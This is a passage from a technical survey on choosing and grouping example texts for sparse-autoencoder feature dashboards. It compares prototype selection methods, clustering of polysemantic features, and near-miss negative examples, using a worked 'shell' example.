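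In a separate test without people, Kim and colleagues used the prototypes to classify handwritten digits, giving each new digit the label of the most similar prototype. The error rate was comparable to that of other selection methods and fell especially fast over the first few prototypes, which is encouraging for a display with room for only a dozen examples.

Some indirect evidence also suggests that people think in terms of prototypes. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) asked people to explain a classifier's mistakes on digits and doodles by editing the images. People made larger edits than they needed to change the classification, and these edits brought the images closer to prototypes of the other class that the researchers had computed with MMD-critic. This suggests that MMD-critic finds examples near people's own idea of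 a class, although it doesn't show that those examples would teach someone a class they didn't know.

### Giving prototypes weights

MMD-critic counts all prototypes equally, so a display with one snippet of each meaning could suggest that the feature activates on artillery as often as on command lines. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype a weight, which must be zero or positive. A reader can understand that one example counts twice as much as another, but a negative weight would be hard to interpret.

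Write $\mu_j$ for the average similarity of example $j$ to the collection and $K$ for the table of all similarities. ProtoDash looks for a small set of examples and weights $w$ that maximise

$$l(w) = w^{\top}\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^{\top}Kw, \qquad w \ge 0$$

At each step, ProtoDash calculates $\mu_j - (Kw)_j$, the witness function with weighted prototypes, for every unused example. It adds the example with the highest value to the set of prototypes, then recalculates all the weights. In effect, the strongest positive criticism of the current set becomes the next prototype.

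For "shell", the first pick is a command-line snippet, which has the highest $\mu$, 0.47. Its weight is also 0.47, which leaves 0.33 − 0.047 = 0.283 for seashells, 0.213 for artillery and 0.094 for the other command-line snippets. A seashell snippet comes second and an artillery snippet third. The final weights are 0.42, 0.27 and 0.19. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22, close to the true proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The squared discrepancy falls from 0.079 with equal weights to 0.048. A dashboard could print the rescaled weight beside each snippet as a rough guide to how much of the activating text it represents.

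With weights, Gurumoorthy and colleagues can also prove a guarantee without the strict limits on similarity. They show that their objective never falls as the set grows and is "weakly submodular" for any symmetric positive definite kernel. The guaranteed fraction still depends on the kernel, because it includes a ratio between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of small parts of the similarity table. Near-duplicates push the smallest eigenvalue towards zero, so removing them before selection improves the guarantee as well as the display.

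Most of the evidence for ProtoDash concerns prediction. The researchers compared it with MMD-critic and k-medoids (a clustering method described below) on handwritten digits, using 200 prototypes chosen from 1,500 images to classify test sets of 5,420. When the test set contained all the digits equally, ProtoDash did slightly worse than k-medoids. It did far better when one digit dominated the test set, because it can choose examples from one dataset to represent another, while the other methods kept choosing a mixture of digits. On data from a large retailer, it picked regular customers who resembled members of a loyalty scheme. Of the 100 with the highest weights, 83 joined the scheme the following year. These results show that the prototypes contain useful information, but a classifier's error rate doesn't measure what a person would learn from them.

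Choosing examples from one dataset to represent another could be useful for features. The examples might come from a cleaner or publicly shareable corpus but be chosen to represent every passage in the training data that activates the feature. This would keep broken markup and private text out of the display.

### Other ways to choose a subset

K-medoids is a clustering method that chooses $k$ real examples as cluster centres, minimising the total distance from every example to its nearest centre. If the distance between "shell" snippets is 1 minus their similarity, one centre of each meaning gives a total of 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, while using the top three snippets as centres gives 2 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.9 = 4.9. In the larger collection, k-medoids with three centres still takes one snippet of each meaning, because another command-line centre would reduce the total less than an artillery centre would.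 From the same collection, MMD-critic picks five command-line snippets before its first seashell snippet, and ProtoDash picks three. K-medoids is preferable when each example should stand for a definite group, so that a snippet can be labelled "represents 89 others". It's a poor choice when the examples vary gradually without forming clear groups, or when the mix of examples should reflect how common each kind is.

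Set cover starts from a threshold for "similar enough" and looks for the fewest examples such that every other example is similar enough to at least one of them. With a threshold of 0.5, three snippets cover all ten "shell" snippets, and three also cover the larger collection of 100. Because it covers every example, set cover suits an audit, where missing a rare case would be a serious problem. But the strict version must also select any example that isn't similar enough to another. Poché and colleagues describe ProtoSelect, a looser version for classifiers that allows some uncovered examples. It balances the number of prototypes against the number of uncovered examples and the number covered by a prototype of the wrong class. For a feature, text that doesn't activate it could serve as the wrong class, which would discourage prototypes that closely resemble such text.

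A determinantal point process draws a random set with probability proportional to the determinant of the set's similarity table, the same determinant that MMD-critic uses to keep its criticisms diverse. For three "shell" snippets, the determinant is 0.972 if all the meanings differ and 0.104 if all are the same, so a set of the first type is about nine times as likely. A draw of three covers all the meanings about 50% of the time, compared with 25% for a plain random draw. The method can also favour high-quality examples, such as those with strong activations. It is useful when different readers should see different varied sets, as in an experiment that needs to separate the effect of a selection rule from the luck of one selection. It is less suited to a fixed display because a draw may miss a meaning, though one can search for the most probable set instead. The method favours variety regardless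 of how common each meaning is.

ProtoDash with separately chosen criticisms seems the best starting point for a general-purpose dashboard, because the weights show what is common and the criticisms show what the prototypes missed. K-medoids would be a good alternative for features whose activating text falls into a few tight groups, as it may when a feature is polysemantic and has several separate meanings.

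### When the population is a feature's activating text

These methods all start with a fixed collection in which every member counts equally. For a feature, someone has to choose that collection. If it contains each activating token once, weak activations may dominate because they are often the most numerous. An alternative is to weight each snippet by its activation, replacing $1/n$ in the formulas with the snippet's share of the total activation.

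For "shell", command-line snippets now count for 66% of the population, seashells for 25% and artillery for 9%. The top three snippets leave a squared discrepancy of 0.164, slightly better than the 0.172 left by one snippet of each meaning. The greedy search does better than both by picking two command-line snippets and one about a seashell (numbers 1, 6 and 2), which leaves 0.051. Artillery is no longer among the prototypes, but an artillery snippet has the highest witness value of those remaining, about +0.07, so it becomes the first criticism.

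Weighting seems the better default if the page also shows criticisms. The prototypes then represent what the feature mostly contributes to the model, and rarer or weaker cases appear under their own heading. Someone who wants to use the feature as a detector should instead count every activation above the detector's threshold equally.

The choice of kernel may matter even more. A kernel based on text embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a passage's meaning, would probably separate seashells from command lines. Over a window of 32 tokens, though, it may mostly reflect the passage's topic, which could have little to do with why the feature activates. A kernel based on wording would make the different meanings look too similar, because every snippet contains "shell". If it raised the similarity between meanings from 0.1 to 0.6, the top three would leave 0.123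 and one snippet of each meaning would leave 0.056, so the varied set would have a much smaller advantage.

Similarity between examples could also be measured using the network's internal state at the activating token. According to Poché and colleagues, newer methods for finding similar examples often compare internal states instead of raw inputs, although there is no consensus on which approach is best. For an SAE feature, every activating token's state contains some of the feature's direction, which makes all the states look more alike. One could subtract $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$ from each state before comparing them. The similarity would then depend on what else the model represents at that token, which is closer to what a reader needs to know.

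These states are long lists of numbers, and *Model Criticism in Latent Space* (2017) reports that the witness function doesn't work well in high dimensions. It adds that the researchers who proposed using the function to criticise models recommended reducing the number of dimensions first. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) instead learns how much weight to give each dimension, by tuning the kernel to distinguish two samples as well as possible. With only a few hundred activating snippets for a feature, this tuning could easily overfit.

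The width of a Gaussian kernel also matters. If the kernel is too narrow, each snippet resembles only itself, and if it's too wide, all snippets look the same. Either way, every set gets the same score. Gurumoorthy and colleagues chose the width by cross-validation, which requires a prediction task. Predicting the activation of snippets held back from the selection would be a natural choice. Kim and colleagues left open the effect of the kernel and how many prototypes and criticisms to use. Until someone has tested this on features, it would be sensible to run the selection once with text embeddings and once with internal states, and to look closely at any snippet that is a criticism under both.

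### An example from vision networks

*TraNCE* (Akpudo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses MMD-critic to help explain image classifiers. The method trains a variational autoencoder to compress a classifier's internal activations into up to 32 concepts. This resembles an SAE, but the dictionary is far smaller and there is a separate one for each image class. MMD-critic then picks training images to represent each concept, and the display shows five of them with a heat map over the relevant region.

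Akpudo and colleagues report occasional duplicate or ambiguous prototypes, and a "feathers" concept whose prototypes came from both the eagle and the macaw folders. The method penalises similarity within the set, but the larger "shell" collection suggests one possible reason for the duplicates. When one kind of example dominates the population, matching the population's proportions can mean showing that kind several times.

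The paper's scores measure how well predictions from the reconstructed activations agree with the classifier's own, not whether MMD-critic's images are better than those with the highest activations. The descriptions of the SAE tools for language models compared in the previous section mention neither MMD-critic nor ProtoDash. Software isn't an obstacle to using MMD-critic, since deel-ai's *MMDCritic* documents a ready-made version and Kim and colleagues published their own code.

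### Are criticisms just noise?

A sceptic might object that the examples least like the prototypes are often ones that shouldn't be in the data, and some of the literature supports this. Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2017) write in *MARGIN* that criticisms often consist of boundary cases, outliers and examples from thinly sampled regions. They assess criticisms by training a classifier only on them and treating a higher error as a sign of better criticisms. Gurumoorthy and colleagues likewise treat it as an advantage of their method that its criticisms for the digit 0 look worse than those of MMD-critic. A dashboard that filled a third of its space with text as poor as those zeros would waste the reader's time.

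Mislabelling is less of a problem for features than for classifiers. A person may have labelled a photograph of a fox as a dog, but a computer calculates a feature's activation, so the snippet did produce that value. The text can still be corrupt, and a weak activation may not mean much. But if a feature activates strongly on corrupt text, its explanation should say so.

The witness function also gives some protection against isolated oddities. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* describes it as measuring "a coherent distributional departure, not isolated improbability". Suppose a collection of 1,000 snippets has the "shell" similarities, and the prototypes miss one garbled snippet and a group of 20 about artillery. The garbled snippet has a witness value of 0.9/1000 = 0.0009. Each artillery snippet has a value of (0.9 + 19 × 0.7)/1000 = 0.0142, about 16 times as much, because it also resembles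 the other 19.

The diversity term weakens this protection. Suppose we add one garbled snippet to the original ten "shell" snippets and keep the command-line and seashell prototypes. The garbled snippet has a witness value of 0.08, against 0.15 for each artillery snippet, so an artillery snippet is chosen first. The second artillery snippet then loses more than 1 point for resembling the first, so the garbled snippet is chosen next if only positive values count. A simple remedy is to require each criticism to have a few close neighbours among the activating snippets, or to recur in a second corpus, before the diversity term is applied. This could exclude a real but very rare case, so the page might link to the rejected candidates.

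Anirudh and colleagues treat finding wrong labels as a separate task, in which they look for examples whose labels disagree with their neighbours' labels. The equivalent for a feature would be a snippet whose activation differs sharply from that of very similar text. Such a snippet may be noise, or it may mark the edge of what the feature responds to. A researcher can find out which by looking at similar text that doesn't activate the feature.

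## Covering every meaning of a polysemantic feature

MMD-critic and ProtoDash can leave out a rare meaning because they match all of a feature's activating text at once. An alternative is to sort the text by meaning first, then reserve space on the page for each one. Several research groups have built methods for this sorting, but their goal was to write better descriptions or split neurons into cleaner parts, not to choose examples.

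### How activation level relates to meaning

In the "shell" example, each meaning has its own part of the activation range. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found something similar in real neurons. They recorded activations in four language models on labelled texts, such as news stories sorted into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. For a given neuron, the activations on one topic formed a roughly bell-shaped curve, and the curves for different topics were often centred on different values. One neuron in Llama-3.2-3B responded mainly to Sci/Tech. Stories near the middle of its Sci/Tech range were about microprocessors, while those near the top included one about subscription prices for Wi-Fi hotspots. (A language model picked out these themes after the researchers had told it the labels and the position in the range, so the illustration is weak evidence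 by itself.)

In a stronger test, the researchers set neurons' activations to zero only when they fell within a topic's range, defined as its average activation plus or minus 2.5 standard deviations. They compared this with switching the same neurons off completely. In GPT-2, on encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, both methods greatly reduced accuracy on the target category, by 78 points with the range and 81 with the neurons off. But accuracy on the other categories fell by only 1.5 points with the range, compared with 15.4 with the neurons off. In Llama, accuracy on the other categories still fell by 66 points with the range, compared with 91 with the neurons off.

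The ranges overlap more than the paper's phrase "minimal overlap" suggests, at least in Llama. An appendix gives an overlap score for every pair of topics, based on how well activation alone distinguishes them. For BERT on the encyclopedia articles, 86% of pairs had an overlap below 25%. For Llama on short messages labelled by emotion, only 4% did, and 42% had an overlap above 75%.

Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons*. Summarising their earlier work on GPT2-XL, they report that a neuron's clusters of meaning overlap across its activation range instead of each occupying a separate segment, though tokens do become more alike in meaning at the very highest activations. They also compared the ten strongest and the ten weakest of each neuron's top 100 tokens in 614 neurons. The strongest tokens were closer on average to the neuron's main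 groups of meaning in 78% of the neurons, but the difference was small, and it was statistically significant in only 23% of the neurons when tested individually.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Pichat and colleagues studied only the first two layers, and only each neuron's top 100 tokens, which cover a narrow part of its activation range. Haider and colleagues took most of their measurements near the end of the network, but they too found heavily overlapping curves in the early layers of GPT-2. Separate curves emerged from about the fifth or sixth of its 12 layers.

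A list of the snippets with the highest activations can leave out one of a feature's meanings even when the activations for its meanings overlap heavily. Suppose a feature has two meanings with 1,000 snippets each, and the activations for each meaning follow a normal curve of the same width. If the averages are one standard deviation apart, the curves overlap by 62%. The top twelve snippets would include an average of only about 0.5 from the weaker meaning, and more than half of such lists would include none.

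The disagreement matters more for sampling by quantile, which would do no better than a plain random draw if activation were unrelated to meaning. To be sure of covering every meaning, someone has to look for the meanings directly.

### Sorting the texts by topic

The most direct way is to cluster the activating texts. PRISM, which Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, does this in four steps:

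1. Run a web corpus through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens, and average the unit's activation over each excerpt.
2. Take the excerpts in the top 1% by average activation, divide them into 1,000 equal percentile steps, and draw one excerpt from each.
3. Turn each excerpt into an embedding and sort the embeddings into five clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns every excerpt to the nearest of five centres, moves each centre to the average of its excerpts, and repeats until the clusters settle.
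4. Show a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) the 20 excerpts with the highest activation in each cluster, with the strongest tokens in brackets, and ask for a short description of what they share.

PRISM produces five descriptions for every unit. To judge whether a unit is polysemantic, Kopf and colleagues embed its descriptions and calculate their average similarity. A low average suggests that the unit has several meanings. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences, and indefinite articles such as "a".

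PRISM's top 1% of excerpts covers a larger share of the activating text for units that are rarely active. A feature that is active on 0.003% of tokens can be active in at most about 1.5% of 512-token excerpts, so the top 1% would include most of its activating text. For a neuron that is active in every excerpt, PRISM leaves out 99% of the activating excerpts.

To test a description, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts that fit it, then checked how often these activated the unit more than random texts did. A score of 0.5 is chance level. They tested about 60 units in each model and compared PRISM with earlier methods that give each unit a single description.

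| Units | Best of PRISM's five | Average of PRISM's five | Earlier method's single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the best score among the five descriptions, which favours PRISM because it gets five attempts and the earlier method gets one. When they gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, about the same as the earlier method's single description. The rise to 0.85 with the neurons' own descriptions is good evidence that PRISM's descriptions contain real information about these neurons. But a page meant to cover every meaning needs all its descriptions to be right, so the average score is more relevant, and PRISM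 has no clear advantage on it. For SAE features, the average score is no better than guessing, possibly because a feature active on a single word hardly changes an average over 512 tokens.

The researchers also repeated the procedure on different quarters of the GPT-2 XL neurons' activation range. Excerpts from the top quarter had a best-of-five score of 0.85, the same as excerpts from the top 1%. Excerpts from the bottom quarter scored 0.69, barely above the 0.65 for borrowed descriptions. A dashboard could therefore draw its pool from much further down than the top 1% without lowering the score on this test, though probably not from the very bottom.

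Only one person, a co-author, has checked the clusters by eye. They labelled the clusters of six units without seeing PRISM's descriptions and rated how varied each unit's meanings were. These ratings agreed well with the automatic score. Running PRISM's whole procedure takes about nine minutes per unit on one graphics processor, or 17 years for a million features, so it suits features someone has already chosen to study.

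### Sorting explanations

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters statements about the texts instead of the texts themselves. GPT-4o reads strongly activating text and writes broad explanations that include every plausible cue. A second step splits these explanations into single conditions, each written as a sentence beginning "This neuron activates when". The method then embeds the sentences and clusters them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds tightly packed groups of points. HDBSCAN determines the number of clusters from the data and can leave isolated points unclustered. Two sentences are enough to form a cluster.

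The sentence nearest the centre of each cluster becomes a draft explanation, which GPT-4o revises up to five times, writing eight candidates each time. Another model predicts the neuron's activations from each candidate, and the method keeps the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

Liu and colleagues applied this to 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revision raised the correlations by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in an early Llama layer. The baseline was the same method without revision, so these gains don't show that sorting the explanations helped. They compared the method with an older one using only example descriptions, without scores.

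The paper shows every stage for one Llama neuron, and this example suggests that the counts of meanings may be unreliable. One of the three original explanations was that the neuron responds strongly to words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final explanations mentions calculation, possibly because HDBSCAN treated those conditions as noise. Two of the six concern the start of a comment in program code and two others concern faulty or unfinished code, so a person might count four meanings instead of six.

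Sentences have an advantage over embedded texts because they can describe form as well as topic. For another neuron, the clusters included ordinary words with altered spelling and long runs of vowels or consonants, which an embedding of a whole passage would probably not separate. To get examples for a dashboard, someone would still have to match each snippet to an explanation, perhaps by asking a language model, and group the unmatched snippets separately.

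### Sorting by what caused the activation

A third approach ignores the text and looks at how the network arrived at the activation. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, do this for vision models, building on PURE, a 2024 method by Dreyer and colleagues. Before any activation function, a unit's value is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below, plus a constant. If $\mathbf{W}$ is the unit's list of weights and $\mathbf{q}$ is the list of activations below, the contribution of each lower unit is an entry in

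$$\mathbf{c} = \mathbf{W} \odot \mathbf{q}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. DUNE collects the image patches that activate a unit most and calculates $\mathbf{c}$ for each. It then scales every $\mathbf{c}$ to the same length, so that the pattern of contributions matters and their size doesn't, and clusters the results with HDBSCAN.

Suppose that four lower units feed the "shell" feature, one that detects the word and three that detect a setting, with contributions like these:

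| Snippet | Word "shell" | Computing | Seaside | Warfare | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (command line) | 2 | 7.8 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| 6 (seashell) | 2 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 9 (artillery) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 3.4 |

The first two rows have a cosine similarity of 0.11, and the last two have a similarity of 0.35. Two command-line snippets would have a similarity of nearly 1, so clustering would recover the three meanings.

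DUNE then replaces the unit with one subunit per cluster. If a lower unit matters clearly more to one cluster, or to a small group of them, than to the others, only the matching subunits get its weight. Otherwise all the subunits share the weight equally. In the example, the computing unit would go to the command-line subunit. If "clearly more" meant at least twice as much, all three subunits would share the word detector. On snippet 1, the command-line subunit would have a value of 7.8 + 0.67 = 8.47 and the other two 0.67 each, which add up to the original 9.8. The subunits' values add up exactly to the original unit's value on every input because the method only divides up the weights, so the network's output doesn't change.

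Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on DINOv2, a large image model. They used the model's own representation to score how similar the images that most activate each unit are to one another. The original units scored 36, the best SAE variant 57, and DUNE's subunits 65. They also tested how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation over the whole image set. DUNE scored 34, the best SAE variant 33, and the original units 10. Replacing the model's representation with an SAE's reconstruction lowered classification accuracy by up to 7 points, while DUNE did not lower it. DUNE's subunits were 92% similar across repeated runs on the same data, compared with 87% for the most stable SAE. No people took part in these tests, but three language models that can read images ranked twelve methods for coherence and put DUNE second.

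According to Bağcı and colleagues, PURE clusters circuits (the routes through the network that produced the activation) with k-means and leaves the network unchanged. They call its split "virtual" because nobody can inspect or adjust the parts separately. A virtual split is enough for choosing examples, since a dashboard needs only the groups. With DUNE's subunits, the dashboard could also show how much of the activation came from each meaning when a visitor types in a sentence.

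An SAE feature's activation also depends on a weighted sum of the entries in a layer's activation vector, so each entry's contribution can be calculated in the same way. But those entries are often polysemantic too, and no one has tested whether the patterns in their contributions would separate a feature's meanings.

### When the groupings disagree

Clustering by topic and clustering by cause can group the same feature's snippets differently. Suppose the "shell" feature simply detected the word, and the setting affected the activation only slightly. Every snippet would then have nearly the same pattern of contributions and fall into one cluster, while text embeddings would still find three topics. Counting the topics would overstate the number of meanings, but a reader would need snippets from all three to see that the right description is "the word 'shell'".

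A feature for command-line shells might respond to ordinary sentences through one set of lower units and to program code through another. Text embeddings might group both under computing, so a display with one example per topic could leave out the code. If the two routes respond to different wording, a reader needs to see an example of each.

A single cluster of contributions is also harder to interpret than several. DUNE examines only the previous layer, so if a unit there already responds to all three kinds of shell, the contributions will look alike even though the network computed the meanings separately in earlier layers. A snippet can also activate the feature through several routes at once. Pichat and colleagues found that the tokens that activate a neuron most strongly tend to be close to several of its groups of meaning, and snippets with these tokens would be hard to assign to one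 cluster.

Topic clusters seem the better starting point for a reader who has to predict activations on new text, because the reader sees the text but not the contributions. Clusters by cause are more useful for editing the network. Bağcı and colleagues, for instance, used subunits to remove an object such as a cake from a model's image captions while keeping more of the rest of the caption than SAEs did. When both groupings are available, the snippets worth checking first are those that share a topic or a cause but not both.

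### How clustering goes wrong

K-means always produces the chosen number of clusters, $k$, so if $k$ is five, it produces five clusters even for a feature with one meaning. Descriptions that nearly repeat one another are a sign of this. PRISM gives the example of a unit for which almost every description mentions units of time. Merging clusters with similar descriptions before assigning any slots fixes the problem.

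Too few clusters will merge meanings. With the similarities used earlier for "shell" and $k$ set to two, k-means would put seashells and artillery together. A language model might describe the pair as "shells that are physical objects", which is true but omits warfare. In other cases the description becomes a list. PRISM described one GPT-2 XL neuron's cluster as "Textile material, food and beverage, medicinal substances", which looks more like a mix of leftover excerpts than a single meaning. Merging can also hide a meaning completely. PRISM bases each description on the 20 strongest excerpts in the cluster, and a weaker meaning may not appear among them, so the problem with top-activating examples recurs within the cluster.

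HDBSCAN doesn't need a preset number of clusters, but it may discard rare meanings. If a cluster needed at least three members, the two artillery snippets would count as noise and disappear from the page. Readers can't notice this error unless the dashboard reports how many snippets belong to no cluster and how strongly they activate the feature. If a large share of snippets is unclustered, or a few unclustered snippets have high activations, there is reason to rerun the algorithm with a smaller minimum cluster size. Someone should also read the unclustered snippets with the highest activations, since a real but rare meaning would be among them.

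Embeddings cause a different problem with features that respond to grammar or layout. Suppose a feature activates on the word "a" before a noun. Clustering embeddings of whole passages would sort its snippets by topic, such as cooking, sport or law, and the varied descriptions would make the feature look highly polysemantic. A reader could spot the mistake because the marked tokens would be the same in every cluster. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that short verbal descriptions may fail to capture complex syntactic patterns. A sensible second attempt would be to embed only a few tokens around the activation, or to cluster by contributions.

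### Dividing the slots

Once the meanings are known, each needs some of the example slots. If the "shell" feature had six slots, divided in proportion to how often each meaning occurs, command lines would get three, seashells two and artillery one.

A reader of this set could conclude that the artillery snippet is an accident. It is one sentence about a mortar shell among five clear cases of other meanings, and people expect some noise near the bottom of a list. Even a reader who takes it seriously can't tell whether the feature responds to mortars, to explosions or to any ammunition, so they may not expect it to activate on "The gun crew loaded another shell."

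Showing two snippets for each of the three meanings solves that problem, because the two artillery snippets have little in common apart from warfare and the word "shell". But a reader would then expect a third of the activating text to be about artillery, when the true share is a fifth. If the page doesn't print activations, the reader may also assume that each meaning activates the feature equally strongly, although artillery accounts for only 9% of the feature's total activation.

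Both errors get worse when one meaning dominates. The larger collection has 90 command-line snippets, eight about seashells and two about artillery. Dividing six slots proportionally would give these meanings five, one and zero examples, so the reader would never learn about artillery. With equal slots, the reader would expect artillery about 17 times as often as it occurs.

Equal slots can mislead readers about how common each meaning is, but the page can correct this by printing each meaning's share of the activating text next to its snippets. Labels can't make up for a missing meaning, so a reasonable rule is to give every meaning two slots and divide the rest by frequency. With twelve slots, this rule would allot 5, 4 and 3 to the meanings in the original "shell" snippets, although only three seashell and two artillery snippets are available. The larger collection would get 7, 3 and 2.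 A feature with more than six meanings wouldn't fit in twelve slots, so the page would need to link to the rest.

The two guaranteed snippets should come from the strong and weak ends of each meaning's range. For "shell", these would be numbers 1 and 5 for command lines, 6 and 8 for seashells, and 9 and 10 for artillery. Printing the activations beside them would show readers that command lines run from 8.4 to 9.8, seashells from 5.1 to 6.2 and artillery from 2.9 to 3.4. None of the studies of PRISM, NeuronScope or DUNE tested how to divide a display between meanings, so the choice of two slots per meaning rests on this reasoning, not on an experiment with readers.

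## Finding near misses that do not activate the feature

Patrick Winston's 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT described a program that learned what an arch is from a short series of block structures. The first was an arch, with two upright bricks supporting a third. In the next structure, the third brick lay on the ground, and the teacher labelled the structure as not an arch. Since nothing else had changed, the program could infer that the uprights must support the top brick. From another structure, whose uprights touched, it learned that an arch needs a gap between them. Winston called these non-arches near misses. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) traces the use of negative examples in machine learning back to this work.

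Winston's teacher also showed the program an arch with a wedge on top, which taught it that the top piece doesn't have to be a brick. Varied activating snippets similarly show what can change while the feature stays active. A dashboard also needs text that doesn't activate the feature, to show what can't change.

### Why random inactive text is not enough

Inactive text is easy to find, but most of it doesn't help rule out a wrong description. Suppose someone has read the top five "shell" snippets and believes that the feature responds to computing in general. A recipe or a football report would fit this belief just as well as the correct description, since neither is about computing. Only an inactive text about computing would count against it. If 5% of the corpus is about computing, a random sample of twelve inactive texts would include no computing text about 54% of the time. A belief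 that the feature responds to Unix administration would be even harder to correct. If that topic makes up 0.5% of the corpus, twelve random inactive texts would miss it 94% of the time.

Unrelated text causes a similar problem in tests of explanations. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe SAE features from their directions and compared its explanations with those from four other sources. In one test, a second model read each explanation and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five "completely unrelated" ones. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average activation on the matching sentences ranged from 17.8 to 28.7 across the five sources. On the unrelated sentences, it ranged only from 0.47 to 0.70, so those sentences barely helped to separate good explanations from poor ones.

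### Where to look for near misses

A program can search a corpus for near misses in several ways. The table shows a near miss that each search might find for the "shell" feature, assuming the feature is inactive on all three.

| Search for inactive text that... | Possible result | Description it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| is close in meaning to an activating snippet | The script runs in any Python interpreter. | "text about running scripts" |
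| activates a feature with a similar direction | Open a terminal and type the following command. | "words for a command-line window" |
| contains the same key token | He hid the money in a shell company. | "the word 'shell' in any sense" |

The search by meaning uses text embeddings to find, for each activating snippet, the most similar text whose activation is below some limit. The limit should apply to every token in the retrieved text, because a reader will assume that nothing in it activates the feature. As with clustering, embeddings of whole passages work poorly for features that respond to grammar or layout.

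The second search uses the SAE's dictionary. Two features with similar directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ add similar content to the reconstruction, so text that activates only one of them may show the limits of what activates the other. The search needs no separate embedding model, but it will find nothing useful if the dictionary has no closely related feature.

The simplest method is to search for texts that contain the key token. This suits features that activate most strongly on the same word each time, such as the "forever" feature described earlier. If a feature responds to a topic through many different words, a text that contains one of them may not closely resemble the examples that activate the feature.

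These searches rule out different mistakes, so a page with room for three near misses could include one from each. Each near miss should also contradict a description that a reader might form from the activating snippets.

### Contrasting pairs of images

The most detailed test of retrieved near misses was done on image models. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) used them to improve the automatic labels given to a unit. It builds on FALCON, an earlier method that collected labels for strongly and weakly activating images and removed any label found in both lists. Only about 20% of neurons met FALCON's criteria for being explainable, and the method mainly explained groups of units.

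Bouanani and colleagues start with the 30 images that most activate a unit. They pair each with the most similar image that activates the unit less than its average over the whole image collection. They measure similarity with CLIP, a model that places images and short texts in the same embedding space.

Requiring near misses to fall below the average activation is strict for an SAE feature that is rarely active. If a feature is active on 0.003% of inputs, with an activation of about 10 each time, its average is 0.0003, so it must be practically inactive on its near misses. A neuron that is always somewhat active could still be moderately active on an image that falls just below its average.

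The researchers use the pairs in two stages. To generate candidate labels, they give a vision-language model (a language model that can read images) a grid of nine activating images and a grid of their nine partners. They ask the model for three concepts, of at most four words each, that are present in all the activating images and absent from the partners. In the comparison prompt, they show only the activating images and ask what those images share.

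The researchers tried both prompts on 200 SAE features. An average of 529 of the 600 candidate labels were distinct with the near misses, compared with 390 without them. The labels also correlated better with the features' activations for all but one of the vision-language models tested. The largest improvement was over 18%. One feature's activating images showed women in various settings, while the paired near misses mostly showed men. From the activating images alone, the model proposed broader labels about people and their activities, but with both grids it consistently proposed labels about women.

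The second stage chooses the best label from a list of candidates. An existing method, SemanticLens, averages the CLIP embeddings of the top images and picks the label whose embedding is closest. Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) first removes from each image's embedding what it shares with its partner:

$$\mathbf{v} = \phi(x^+) - \gamma\,\langle \phi(x^+), \phi(x^-)\rangle\,\phi(x^-)$$

Here $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$ are the embeddings of the activating image and its partner, both of length 1, and $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, controls how much to remove. CSP then adds up the results for all 30 images, giving more weight to those with higher activations.

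Suppose a unit responds to cartons, but its top images show cats sitting in them. In a simplified embedding with one dimension for "carton" and one for "cat", an activating image might be (0.6, 0.8). SemanticLens would choose "cat", because 0.8 is greater than 0.6. If the partner shows a cat without a carton, its embedding is (0, 1), and the similarity between the two images is 0.8. CSP then leaves (0.6, 0) with $\gamma = 1$ and (0.6, 0.4) with $\gamma = 0.5$, so the label is "carton" in both cases.

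To test a label, the researchers generated new images from it and measured the unit's average activation on them as a percentage of its maximum on real images. They tested 200 units in each of four models, choosing labels from a fixed vocabulary. CLIP-Dissect also uses no near misses.

| Units | SemanticLens | CLIP-Dissect | CSP, γ = 0.5 | CSP, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 channels | 35.3 | 36.2 | 37.4 | 37.1 |
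| ResNet-50 channels | 28.2 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 34.4 |
| SAE features (TopK) | 50.4 | 53.2 | 57.3 | 57.2 |
| SAE features (standard) | 29.0 | 33.4 | 32.3 | 34.7 |

CSP with $\gamma = 1$ beats both other methods in every row, though its lead over CLIP-Dissect is only 1 to 4 points. For one SAE feature, the other methods gave the label "spider" or "garden spider", while CSP gave "spider web". Only CSP's label activated the feature strongly. The partner images showed spiders and insects without webs.

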